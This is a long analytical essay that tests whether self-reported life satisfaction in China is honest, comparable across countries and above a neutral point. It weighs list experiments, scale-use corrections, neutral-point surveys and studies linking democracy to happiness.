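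Carelessness could explain more of Nicholson and Huang's results on trust. If a third of their sample had answered at random and everyone else had told the truth both times, the list estimates would have been 77% trusting the central government and 65% trusting local government. They found 77% and 67%. Their result on the term limit is harder to explain this way, because random answers pull an estimate toward 50%, and theirs fell from 60% to 37%. The margin of error is wide, but this is probably their best evidence that people were hiding an opinion, and it concerns a decision that the leadership had just taken and clearly wanted people to support.

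Dai's survey gives a stronger reason for caution about the method. Dai concluded that people in Beijing were franker about economic matters than about fundamental political ones. But the largest gap in the survey, 36 points, was on the only economic statement, that people should own their homes forever and be free to sell them. 87% agreed when asked directly, compared with 51% by the list method. Homeowners in China have only a time-limited right to use the land, so agreeing is, if anything, a mild criticism of the law, and fear would have made the direct figure lower than the list figure. Dai thinks that many people were unsure and that the direct question made them choose a side. That may be right, but if uncertainty can produce a 36-point gap, it could also have produced some of the 20-point gap on the political system.

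Dai also found that 56% of the people who answered directly thought reports of top leaders' large private wealth were probably true. They gave this answer to a stranger in a subway station, on a subject the government censors. Fear evidently did not stop all criticism in Beijing, at least in 2013–14.

These experiments suggest that between 5% and 30% of Chinese respondents claim political support they do not feel. Under most of the estimates, a majority still supports the government.

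### Silence as a sign of fear

Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor combined 21 studies of authoritarian regimes and found that people overstated their support by 14 percentage points on average. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 80% of people supported Vladimir Putin, while 87% said they did when asked directly. Russia has since become much more repressive, so the 7-point gap may no longer hold. People in China seem to falsify their answers more than people in most autocracies where researchers have run these experiments, although China's larger gaps come from online surveys, where careless answers are a particular worry.

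There are too few list experiments to compare dozens of countries, so two other political scientists used the World Values Survey instead. They calculated how often people gave no answer or said "don't know" to questions about their government, democracy and human rights. They then subtracted the rate for three questions they considered harmless, including one about life satisfaction. The gap averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. Most authoritarian countries had gaps similar to those of democracies, but China's gaps in 2001, 2007 and 2012 were among the largest.

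A low score on this index need not mean that people are answering freely. Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, argues that moderate fear makes people say "don't know", whereas strong fear makes them praise the government. In Shamaileh's model, answers run from 1 (most critical) to 5 (most supportive), with "don't know" in the middle at 3. People weigh the cost of displeasing the regime, *d*, against the discomfort of misstating their own opinion, *c*. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the best answer is a weighted average:

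(*d* × regime's preferred answer + *c* × own opinion) ÷ (*d* + *c*)

For a critic whose honest answer is 1 and whose *c* is 0.5, the formula gives about 1.7 when *d* is 0.1, so the critic chooses 2, a mildly critical answer. When *d* is 0.5, the result is 3, and the critic says "don't know". When *d* is 0.9, it is about 3.6, and the critic chooses 4 and appears to support the government. As repression increases, the number of people who refuse to answer first rises and then falls, so a very repressive country can end up with the same score as a free one.

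Uzbekistan fits this pattern. Fewer than 3% of respondents there said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2% gave no answer. Uzbekistan scored low on the index, as did the United Kingdom, though criticism was common in the United Kingdom. In Pakistan in 2001, by contrast, people often declined to answer, yet more than half said they had little or no confidence in their government. Shamaileh thinks that, among the countries with high scores, only China shows signs of widespread reluctance to express dissent.

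A high response rate on the ladder question does not prove that people answer it honestly. Nearly everyone answers questions about happiness, but this could be because they find the questions harmless or because they feel safest saying they are happy.

### From political support to happiness

There is good reason to expect people to be more honest about happiness than about politics. Everyone in China knows which answer the government wants when they are asked whether they support Xi Jinping. But a person can choose step 4 on the ladder without blaming the government or anyone else, since they might be thinking of a bad back, a divorce or a low wage. Respondents may still want to impress an interviewer or avoid seeming ungrateful, but people do this in democracies too, so the resulting bias would partly cancel out in a comparison with Taiwan.

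The scores also suggest that people in autocracies are willing to report bad lives. Afghanistan has one of the world's most repressive governments and the world's lowest ladder score, and scores in Egypt and Venezuela have fallen far. In China, reported life satisfaction fell in the 1990s, and far fewer people said in 2023 than in 2014 that their family's economic situation had improved. If fear pushed everyone toward the approved answer, China's ladder scores should be close to the top of the scale, like its political approval ratings. Instead they average near 6, so many respondents could be admitting that their lives are mediocre, though some may still be adding a point or two.

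A political purge in Shanghai in 2006 allowed a closer test. On 25 September, state television announced that the authorities had dismissed Chen Liangyu, the city's popular party secretary, and were investigating him for corruption. Interviewers for the China General Social Survey were already working in the city, and spoke to 119 residents before the news and 281 afterward. *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2016) compared the two groups, using changes in other provinces over the same period to allow for national trends.

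After the purge, people in Shanghai became more likely to agree with statements such as that following the government can never be wrong. An index of these answers rose by up to 35% of a standard deviation, while reported happiness fell by 51% of a standard deviation. Jiang and Yang found no similar fall in happiness on the same date in 2005. They also found that, after the purge, people expressed more political support to older interviewers, whom they may have been more likely to mistake for officials.

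Residents became more careful about politics and reported more support, but they also admitted that they felt worse. If they had treated happiness as a test of loyalty, their reported happiness should have risen too. Jiang and Yang also tested the questions on 311 people online in 2013, asking some for their own answers and others for the answers most people would give. The two sets of answers differed on the political questions but not on happiness, which suggests that people felt no need to hide how happy they were.

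One purge is limited evidence, and the estimated effect is surprisingly large for the dismissal of a politician. A fall of half a standard deviation would be about one point on the ladder, more than the gap between China and Taiwan. With only 119 people in the first group, the margin of error is at least 20% of a standard deviation, and the people interviewed later may have differed in ways that Jiang and Yang's statistical adjustments did not capture. We can also infer little about the starting level from a change, because the fall would have looked the same if everyone in Shanghai had added a point to their happiness both before and after the purge. And in 2006 Chinese people had less reason to worry about digital surveillance than they do now.

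### Reasons to doubt happy answers

Less reassuringly, Nicholson and Huang found that people who reported high life satisfaction overstated their trust in both central and local government, while those who reported low satisfaction overstated only their trust in the central government. Their explanation is that people with comfortable lives have more to lose by annoying the authorities. But some people may give favorable answers to every question, including the one about their own lives. If so, some of the reported high satisfaction is as unreliable as the reported trust.

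Nicholson and Huang found some support for this second explanation when they measured self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to make a good impression. People who did this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Such people might also claim to be happy. But self-monitoring made no significant difference to overstatement about local government or the term limit, so it can't fully explain how people answer.

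Studies disagree about who falsifies their answers most. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Jiang and Yang found it among the wealthy, the highly educated, daily internet users, public employees and people in their fifties. Dai found that older people and probationary party members hid more. If the wealthy and well connected are the most cautious, Gallup's switch to a web panel could have made the problem worse, because such people are easier to recruit online. The switch also removed the interviewer, which may make it easier to admit unhappiness, although people who fear online surveillance may still feel watched.

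Ethnic minorities may have especially strong reasons to hide unhappiness. In the California researchers' June 2020 survey, minority respondents were slightly more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but in the list experiments their support was about 20 points lower. Only around 200 people in each survey belonged to a minority, so the difference is imprecise, but it suggests that fear can make the less supportive group appear more supportive. A Uyghur whose relatives are in detention might reasonably think any complaint is dangerous, including choosing a low step on the ladder.

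Because happiness and political trust are linked, some people also suspect that the two questions measure the same thing. In *Happy citizens trust their rulers*, Zhang, Howley and Hetschko (2025) used surveys that followed the same Chinese people from 2012 to 2018, and found that greater life satisfaction makes people trust local officials more. Earlier research had found that trust also raises life satisfaction. To separate cause from effect, Zhang and colleagues looked at changes in satisfaction associated with things that should have no direct connection to politics, such as a recent fever or cough, closeness to one's parents or children, and how attractive the interviewer found the respondent.

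Their results suggest that the answers contain real information about people's lives, because their method works only if reported satisfaction responds to such private matters. A correlation between satisfaction and trust therefore does not prove falsification, since a happy person may sincerely give the government credit. (Whether contentment counts if propaganda helped to produce it is a separate question.) But the correlation also gives officials a reason to care about the answers. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that county leaders in China are more likely to win promotion where residents trust them more. If officials came to think happiness scores affected their careers, they might start encouraging people to give higher ones.

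The list experiments described above all concern politics, so they cannot show how many people exaggerate their happiness. To measure that, researchers could add a statement such as "I am satisfied with my life" to a list. They could also randomize whether people answer to an interviewer or on a private questionnaire, or whether they are told that a university or a government agency is running the survey. The last comparison would be especially useful because, as Shamaileh notes, people in many countries believe that the government is behind the surveys they answer. A list experiment would give only the share of people who are satisfied. To correct an average ladder score, researchers would also need to know how much each person exaggerates.

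### How much exaggeration would it take?

Although nobody knows how much people exaggerate, it is possible to work out how much exaggeration would change the conclusion. If a share *k* of respondents overstate their ladder score by *d* points on average, and everyone else answers honestly, the true average is the published score minus *k* × *d*. For the score of 5.92 that Arepo quoted, this gives:

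| Share who overstate | By 1 point | By 2 points | By 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.82 | 5.72 | 5.62 |
| 30% | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.02 |
| 50% | 5.42 | 4.92 | 4.42 |
| Everyone | 4.92 | 3.92 | 2.92 |

Using China's more recent score of 6.07 would raise every figure by 0.15. The 30% row is a fairly pessimistic case, since it assumes that as many people misstate their happiness as misstate their political support in the larger estimates. An overstatement of 3 points is also large, because someone who privately places their life on step 3 would have to tell the pollster 6.

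For the true average to be as low as 2, respondents would have to overstate their answers by 3.9 points on average. If only 30% of them were exaggerating, each would have to add about 13 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10. Lying could not plausibly hide an average of 2, because fear would have to make nearly everyone exaggerate enormously, and the Shanghai survey suggests that people do not treat the happiness question that way.

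If the neutral point is higher, much less overstatement is needed to bring the true average down to it. The published average is only 0.92 points above a neutral point of 5, so the gap would disappear if 31% of people overstated their satisfaction by 3 points, or 46% by 2. Falsification on that scale would be surprising given the evidence from Shanghai, but existing studies cannot rule it out.

Hidden dissatisfaction could also weaken the claim that life in China is nearly as good as life in Taiwan. If China's true average were 5.02 and people in Taiwan answered honestly, the gap would be 1.65 points instead of 0.75. With a neutral point of 2, China's average surplus would fall from 84% of Taiwan's to 65%. With a neutral point of 5, it would fall from 55% to about 1%.

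Exaggeration would most distort estimates of how many people are struggling. In the earlier illustration of how Chinese answers might be spread, about one person in ten reported step 3 or lower. If a random 30% of respondents had added 3 points to their real score, the true average would be only 0.9 points lower than the reported one, but about one person in four would really be at step 3 or lower, more than twice the reported share.

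## Which score marks a life worth living

The third step of the argument, that people's scores lie above the neutral point, requires more than honest answers. A score of 6 also has to mean roughly the same level of wellbeing whoever gives it, and somebody has to decide which score is neutral. Psychologists and economists have studied whether scores are comparable between people for decades. Only a handful of surveys have examined where the neutral point lies, all of them small or unpublished, and their results range from below 1 to above 6.

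### Why the same life can get different scores

Two people whose lives are going equally well may give them different scores. Translation is part of the reason, since a word for "satisfied" that means having no complaints sets a lower bar than one that means being delighted. Someone who learned as a child that boasting is rude may also say 6 where a less modest neighbour would say 8. When such habits differ between countries, a large sample does not cancel them out as it would if they were random.

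Many people also simplify the scale by rounding to 0, 5 or 10. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* gives extreme examples from the Global Flourishing Study, whose respondents answered both the ladder and the life satisfaction question. In Egypt, the most common life satisfaction answer was 10 among people at every step of the ladder. In Tanzania, people who put themselves at 0 on the ladder most often gave life satisfaction a 0 too, but nearly half as many gave it a 10 as gave it a 0. Some of these respondents may have been answering almost at random.

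China's average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey was 2.4 points higher than its ladder score in Gallup's poll for the same years, while in the United States and Canada the gap was 0.1 points or less. The World Values Survey numbers its scale from 1 instead of 0, but Americans and Canadians used that scale too, so it can't explain much of China's gap. Mistranslation can't fully explain it either, since African averages also differed between the two surveys on an identical question. The gap is worrying because a neutral point of 5 is close to China's average in Gallup's poll but far below its average in the World Values Survey.

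The same paper is more reassuring about what makes lives better or worse. It estimated how 15 circumstances, including unemployment, marriage and income, relate to answers to each of the two questions in 22 countries, and the results mostly agreed, even in Egypt. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the harm done by unemployment even when the absolute level of the answers is doubtful, but the argument about authoritarian futures depends on that level.

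### Correcting the scale with described strangers

Researchers can try to measure how people use a scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people whom respondents rate on the same scale as their own lives. One vignette describes a 40-year-old woman with a happy marriage, a family income of about £31,400 and severe back pain that keeps her awake at night. If people in one country gave her an average of 5 and people in another gave her 6, the first group would seem to use lower numbers for the same life. Researchers would then raise the first group's ratings of their own lives by about a point before comparing the two countries. In practice, they estimate a separate adjustment for each part of the scale.

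*Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works only if respondents picture the same life when they read the description and judge the stranger by the standards they apply to themselves. Both assumptions are doubtful when comparing political systems. Back pain is worse where treatment is hard to get, so people in a country with poor clinics may correctly expect the woman to be less satisfied. The second assumption fails for modesty, because a person who lowers their own score out of modesty has no reason to lower a stranger's.

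The wording also matters. Samuelsson and colleagues tested two sets of three vignettes on 128 people in the UK. Only 78% of those who read the older set, which focuses on income and health, ranked the three people in the intended order. Everyone who read the new set, which says more about how the people feel, ranked them as intended. This suggests that feelings are easier to convey than circumstances, at least to British readers.

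In the most relevant vignette study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico in the early 2000s how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently ended seven decades of rule by one party. After King's team used vignettes to correct for differences in scale use, the order reversed. This could happen without anyone lying, because people who expect little influence may call a small amount a lot. Scale use may distort answers about happiness less, since people don't need to live under another government to know what feeling miserable is like. According to Samuelsson and colleagues, vignette studies of wellbeing generally find that people use scales differently, but that the biases are usually too small to reverse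 an effect.

Some scholars have suspected the opposite bias, that people in some countries overstate their unhappiness. In the 1990s Russians reported some of the lowest happiness in the world, and sceptics blamed the translation or a national habit of gloominess. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven tested these explanations in *Are the Russians as Unhappy as They Say They Are?* (2001) and concluded that Russians were as unhappy as they said, and had good reasons to be. His result is some evidence that large differences between countries reflect real differences in people's lives. It can't rule out a bias of about half a point, which is roughly the gap between China and Taiwan.

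### Bond and Lang's objection to averages

Nobody knows whether the points on the scale are equally far apart. Going from 7 to 8 might be a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 5, but an average counts them equally. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that rankings of average happiness therefore depend on an assumption that researchers cannot test from the answers.

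Suppose everyone in one country answers 6, while half the people in another answer 3 and the other half answer 8. The second country averages 5.5, so the first looks happier. But if going from 6 to 8 adds as much wellbeing as four points elsewhere on the scale, each 8 should count as 10, and the second country's average rises to 6.5, above the first. The answers fit both assumptions equally well, because they show only that 8 is better than 6. A ranking avoids this objection only if the higher-ranked country has at least as large a share of people at or above every score.

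Defenders of happiness surveys reply that the spacing would have to be very uneven to overturn most findings. Samuelsson and colleagues cite work by the economists Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik that reaches this conclusion, and their own small survey suggests that the spacing is roughly even. In it, 56% of respondents said they had treated the points on the life satisfaction scale as equally spaced. Respondents also rated the darkness of circles and the width of angles from 0 to 10, and their ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the true values. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a review of the evidence, concludes that any departures from equal spacing, or from a common scale, are small enough that few practical conclusions would need revising.

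*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people treated the steps between wellbeing scores as close to equal. It then re-examines more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing. Allowing for mildly unequal steps hardly ever changed whether something was estimated to raise or lower wellbeing, but estimates of the size of one effect relative to another were unreliable.

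The claim that life in China is nearly as good as life in Taiwan compares how far the two countries score above the neutral point. The earlier figure, which put China's surplus over a neutral point of 2 at 84% of Taiwan's, assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, and it could change a good deal if the steps are unequal. The share of people below the neutral point is more robust, because stretching the scale doesn't move anyone from one side of that point to the other.

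### The case for 0, for 5 and for something in between

Economists need a neutral point whenever they compare saving lives with improving them. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of a person who would live another 30 years at a life satisfaction of 7. With a neutral point of 5, saving that person is worth 2 points of wellbeing a year, or 60 in total. With a neutral point of 2, it is worth 5 points a year, or 150 in total.

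Some economists have set the neutral point at 0, which makes the arithmetic easy. But nobody can report a score below 0, so even a life of constant agony could not count as worse than no life at all. The third step of the argument would then be true by definition, whatever a regime did to people.

The midpoint has a better rationale on a life satisfaction scale. A person at 5 is presumably neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so if wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, their wellbeing is zero. But in the World Happiness Report scores listed in Happier Lives Institute's *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026), 46 of 147 countries average below 5 on the ladder, including India, Kenya and Ghana. A neutral point of 5 would imply that the average Indian's life is bad for them, and that a doctor who extends it does harm. Few people believe this, although it could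 be true despite being unpleasant.

A value between 0 and 5 avoids both results, but Dupret and Plant admit it lacks a theoretical justification. They suggest that the right value may depend on what wellbeing is. For a hedonist, 5 could be neutral on a happiness scale, where it means neither happy nor unhappy, but not neutral on a life satisfaction scale. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of people's judgments of their own lives can let each person set the neutral point. The two views may agree more than they seem to, because people who put the neutral point near 2 on life satisfaction may expect their happy and unhappy moments to balance at that level.

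### What people say when researchers ask them

Dupret and Plant collected eight results from five surveys and converted the results on a 0–100 scale to a 0–10 scale.

| What respondents had to judge | Respondents | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder step at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Kenya and Ghana | 0.56 |
| Life satisfaction at which their life would stop being worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
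| Trade-offs between the length and quality of life | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| Level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | The same 1,800 | 2.54 |
| Point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
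| Minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The UK figures of 1.26 and 5.30 both come from the pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues, and they differ so much because respondents were asked two different questions. When asked where they would be on the scale if they were as satisfied as dissatisfied, 69.5% said 5. When asked at what point their life would stop being worth living, disregarding its effects on others, 48% said 0 and 21.5% said 1. Most respondents evidently thought a very dissatisfying life could still be worth living.

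Respondents may have meant that they expected some happiness even in a life they judged a failure. They may also have ignored the instruction to leave other people out of it, or imagined a bad year instead of a bad lifetime. Some may feel it is wrong to call any life not worth living unless it is truly miserable. Samuelsson and colleagues mention all these possibilities and say they are unsure whether their result is a valid estimate of the neutral point.

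Only the survey in Kenya and Ghana used the ladder itself to ask about death. For *Measuring people's preferences*, the research organisation IDinsight interviewed more than 1,800 people on low incomes about how they weighed saving lives against receiving cash, but the answer of 0.56 comes from just 70 of them. People who have lived with severe poverty may know better than British respondents how much of life it leaves intact, but they may also have come to expect very little.

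The British government's guidance on valuing wellbeing uses a neutral point of 2, based on a survey of 75 people by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues. That survey used time trade-offs, in which people choose between a longer life in a poor state and a shorter life in a better one. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, because the paper is not publicly available, the sample is small and the method was designed for health. But people do seem willing to trade length of life for satisfaction. In another British study, *Sick but satisfied*, respondents chose between health scenarios of different lengths, and describing a scenario as low in satisfaction made them more likely to prefer dying sooner in full health.

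The think tank Rethink Priorities found values of 2.49 and 6.05 using a scale that combined pain, suffering, unhappiness and pleasure. The higher value concerns whether a year is acceptable, which is a different question because someone can call a year unacceptable without preferring to be dead.

The survey by Jamison and colleagues matters most here because 600 of its 1,800 respondents were in China. Dupret and Plant give only combined averages for the three countries, which could hide a different neutral point in China. A separate Chinese figure would also help account for differences in how people use the scale. If modesty leads Chinese respondents to give low numbers to everything, they will choose a low number for the neutral point too, and the distance between that point and their rating of their own lives will be about right.

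The average of all eight results is 2.82, or 2.58 with more weight on larger samples. Neither is a good estimate of the neutral point. The first mixes answers to different questions, and 88% of the weight in the second comes from one unpublished survey whose respondents count twice. Without the two questions that don't ask about death, non-existence or a life worth living, the simple average falls to about 1.9. A neutral point between 1 and 2.5 fits what most respondents said, but 5 is a serious possibility for anyone who thinks that people who are dissatisfied overall have negative wellbeing, whatever they say about wanting to live.

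### The hours people would skip

Another approach is to ask about moments instead of whole lives. To consider whether most people's lives are good for them, the philosopher William MacAskill used an unpublished survey by the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Fast Company Middle East, the survey had 8,500 respondents, who recorded at random times what they were doing and how long it would last. The researchers then asked them whether they would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would blink and find themselves drinking it.

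People chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours. A blog post, *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022), takes this to mean that almost six and a half hours a day were not worth experiencing. That may be right, though someone looking forward to dinner might skip a pleasant walk home. It doesn't follow that life is only slightly better than nothing, because the figure doesn't measure how good or bad each hour is. If the skipped hours are mildly boring and rate −1 each, and the others rate +2, a 16-hour day adds up to +12.8. If the skipped hours are painful and rate −3, and the others rate only +1, the total is −9.6.

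The psychologists therefore also weighed experiences against one another, and for about 12% of people the good ones did not outweigh the bad. MacAskill separately combined life satisfaction scores from around the world with neutral points like those in the table, which puts about 5–10% of people below neutral. The two results are similar but don't confirm each other, because they measure different things in different populations. *Global life satisfaction distribution* quotes MacAskill's warning that satisfaction surveys "do not provide much guidance on people's absolute level of wellbeing".

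For a hedonist, the skipping survey is probably the best design available, since it finds a neutral point without a numbered scale. Respondents only have to decide whether living through an hour is better than skipping it. Running the survey in China or Vietnam would give more direct evidence on the third step than another round of ladder scores.

### A life worth continuing and a life worth starting

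Most of the questions in the table are about lives already under way. A person with children, plans and a fear of dying can have good reason to continue a life they would not have chosen to begin. But the comparison with extinction is mainly about people who don't exist yet. Using the survey results for that comparison assumes that the same threshold applies to continuing a life and to starting one, and the threshold for starting one could well be higher.

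Respondents in the survey by Jamison and colleagues set the neutral point at nearly the same level whether policies saved people from dying (2.39) or from non-existence (2.54). *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But participants also made some odd judgments, such as preferring to add suffering people to an already miserable world if doing so raised average happiness, which makes their intuitions a weak basis for a precise threshold.

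Philosophers disagree much more. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) discusses David Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more people. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss it. On this view, no score is high enough to make a life worth starting, whether in China or in Finland. Someone who accepts it has no reason to use the argument about authoritarian futures, but can't object to those futures in particular, since a democratic future would also be worse than extinction.

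Under more moderate theories, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a critical level set above neutral. If the neutral point for continuing a life is 2 and the critical level for starting one is 4, China's average of 5.9 is still high enough, but it exceeds the critical level by only 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the neutral point.

### How many people fall below the neutral point

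If scores follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of people below a neutral point *N* is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of (*N* − *m*) ÷ *s*. With the Chinese score of 5.92 that Arepo quoted and an assumed standard deviation of 2.3, a neutral point of 5 is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. About 34% of people would then be below neutral, compared with about 4% if the neutral point were 2. The standard deviation is slightly larger than the 2 points assumed earlier because a test of the optimistic claim should not understate how many people are near the bottom.

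The table shows the same calculation for the earlier, fairly pessimistic case in which 30% of respondents overstate their score by 3 points, and for China's latest score. It also includes two democracies with roughly similar incomes per person, using scores from the Happier Lives Institute's list. Every row uses the same standard deviation.

| Population | Mean | Below 1.3 | Below 2 | Below 2.5 | Below 5 |
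|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, as Arepo quoted it | 5.92 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 34% |
| China, adjusted for overstatement | 5.02 | 5% | 9% | 14% | 50% |
| China, latest score | 6.07 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| Dominican Republic | 6.09 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| Brazil | 6.63 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 24% |

Four percent of China's population aged 15 and over is about 50 million people, and 34% is about 400 million. Moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 therefore makes far more difference than replacing China with Brazil.

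The adjusted row subtracts 0.9 points from everyone's score. Subtracting 3 points from only the exaggerators' scores instead raises the share below 2 from 9% to 13%, while the share below 5 stays close to half.

The comparison with democracies is also uncertain. The Dominican Republic's average is indistinguishable from China's, and Colombia's, at 6.04, is slightly lower. Brazil's is higher, but if its answers had a standard deviation of 2.7, about 4% of Brazilians would be below 2, as in China. Latin Americans also tend to answer wellbeing questions differently from East Asians, so Brazil's higher average may partly reflect how people use the scale. At similar incomes, at least, the surveys don't show that an authoritarian government leaves many more people below neutral.

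Rounding makes the 5 column less certain than the others. People must answer in whole numbers, and on the first row's assumptions about 27% would choose 4 or lower and 16% would choose 5. The calculation counts roughly half of those who choose 5 as below neutral. If many people choose 5 because it is a convenient middle answer, their true position could be anywhere between 3 and 7.

A survey also records how people feel about their lives now, and a life can be worth living despite a terrible year. Suppose half of the variance in Chinese answers comes from temporary troubles and careless responses. The standard deviation of people's long-run scores would then be about 1.6, and the share below 2 would fall from 4% to under 1%. The share below 5 would fall only to 29%, because many people score close to 5.

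Total wellbeing across a population depends on how far people are from neutral as well as how many are on each side. With a mean of 5.92 and a neutral point of 5, people above neutral add 1.45 points per head of population and people below it subtract 0.53. The total is positive unless a point below neutral counts at least 2.7 times as much as a point above it, a weighting that some people who give priority to suffering would accept. With a neutral point of 2, it would have to count nearly a hundred times as much. With the adjusted mean of 5.02 and a neutral point of 5, the two sides almost cancel, and even a small extra weight on suffering makes the total negative.

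### Which claims survive every plausible neutral point

By people's own reports, the average life in China is above neutral if the neutral point is 5 or lower. Every figure in the surveys is in that range except the balance point of 5.30 and the 6.05 for a minimally acceptable year. Neither of those two singles out China. A neutral point of 6.05 would put the average life in 82 of 147 countries below neutral, including South Korea and Portugal, so anyone who adopts it should be nearly as worried about many democratic futures. After the adjustment for overstatement, China's average is still above 5, but only by 0.02 points, which is much less than the uncertainty in either number.

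It is less certain that most people in China have lives above neutral. With a neutral point of 2.5 or lower, most do, even after the adjustment. With a neutral point of 5, about two-thirds do if people answered accurately, and about half do if they exaggerated as much as the pessimistic case assumes.

No such claim holds for authoritarian states in general. Afghanistan's average is above neutral only if the neutral point is set at one of the two lowest survey results, and the averages for Egypt and Myanmar are between 2.5 and 5.

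The claim that an authoritarian future would be nearly as good as a democratic one depends on both a low neutral point and roughly equal differences in wellbeing between successive scores. The evidence for each is weaker than the evidence that China's average is above 2.

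## How much of a country's score is due to its regime

The fourth step of the argument is that life under the regime causes the scores. A woman in Chengdu may put herself on step 6 because of a good marriage, cheap medical care, thirty years of growth or the absence of war. The government helped bring about some of these but had little to do with others. If authoritarian rule lowers scores a lot, a democratic future would be much better than an authoritarian one. If it barely affects them, the regime does the average person little harm but also deserves little credit. In that case, an optimist can't assume that people would be as content under a similar regime in a poorer or more violent country.

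National averages mostly follow living conditions that both democratic and authoritarian governments can provide. In Helliwell and colleagues' model, six variables explain more than three-quarters of the variation across countries and years: income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, satisfaction with one's freedom, generosity and perceived corruption. With the other variables held constant, ladder scores are about 0.18 points higher with five more years of healthy life expectancy, and 0.28 points higher when the share of people who have someone to count on rises by ten percentage points. Cultural differences matter too, since Latin American countries average about half a point more than the model predicts.

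None of the six variables measures democracy. The freedom variable is based on whether people say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, which need not involve politics. In the 2021 World Happiness Report, about 90% of Chinese respondents said they were satisfied, compared with about 78% in Taiwan.

### Comparing democracies with autocracies

*Varieties of democracy and life satisfaction* (Bromo, Pacek and Radcliff, 2024) compares ladder scores in 103 countries in the early 2010s. It uses five V-Dem indices of democracy, each running from 0 to 1, and holds constant national income, unemployment, welfare spending, the share of old people, social support and the quality of government. The table shows how much higher the ladder score is for a country at 1 on each index than for a country at 0. The last column gives 95% ranges calculated from the paper's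 standard errors.

| Index | What it covers | Difference in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | Civil society, referendums, local and regional government | 1.02 | 0.31 to 1.73 |
| Polyarchy | A broad mix of institutions and civil liberties | 0.62 | 0.03 to 1.21 |
| Liberal | Individual rights, courts and a legislature that limit the executive | 0.53 | −0.08 to 1.14 |
| Deliberative | Public debate and consultation | 0.47 | −0.18 to 1.12 |
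| Egalitarian | Equal rights and equal access to power | 0.42 | −0.42 to 1.26 |

All five estimates are positive, but only two of the ranges exclude zero. When Bromo and colleagues put all the indices into one model, only participatory democracy still had a clear link with satisfaction. Polyarchy in their sample runs from 0.08 to 0.92 rather than across the whole scale, so the estimated gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring countries is about half a point on the ladder (0.84 × 0.62).

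That half-point estimate could be too low. Bromo and colleagues note that their measure of government quality is broad enough to serve as an indicator of democracy. If voters make officials more honest, controlling for honesty removes part of the effect of voting. The estimate could also be too high, because data from a single point in time can't separate the effect of democracy from the effect of whatever made some countries democratic, such as long-standing trust in strangers.

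Competent government seems to matter more than elections. In the same data, the difference between the worst-governed and best-governed countries is associated with about one point, twice the figure for polyarchy. *How's Your Government?* (John Helliwell and Haifang Huang, 2008), which used the World Values Survey, also found that satisfaction in poor and badly governed countries depended mainly on honest and efficient services. Electoral democracy became more important once countries were richer and better run. *Is It Culture or Democracy?* (David Dorn and colleagues, 2007) compared 28 countries and found that people in the more democratic ones were happier even after adjusting for income, language and religion, especially where democracy was well established. Its happiness question had four possible answers, so the result can't be converted into ladder points.

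### Following countries through a change of regime

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same country over time, which removes fixed differences between countries, such as language. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues did this in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), using surveys from 1981 to 2007. They argued that economic growth, democratization and social tolerance had made people happier by giving them a stronger sense of free choice.

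Their evidence on democracy itself was weaker. *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being* (Prati, 2024) reports that their models of 41 countries linked more democracy at the start with lower happiness and life satisfaction afterward. Changes in democracy went with a slight rise in an index combining the two, but not with changes in either one alone. One explanation is that many unhappy countries were becoming democratic at the time, while satisfaction in older democracies had leveled off.

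Prati's own study covers 166 countries from 2005 to 2021, with 22 transitions from democracy to autocracy and 18 in the other direction. It uses the year just before each transition as a baseline, compares the country's ladder scores in earlier and later years with it, and uses countries without a transition to estimate how scores would have changed otherwise. The estimated effects of a turn to autocracy range from −0.22 to +0.02 points in the year of the transition and the six years after it. Scores were 0.18 points higher three years after a turn to democracy, but there was no clear gain in the other years.

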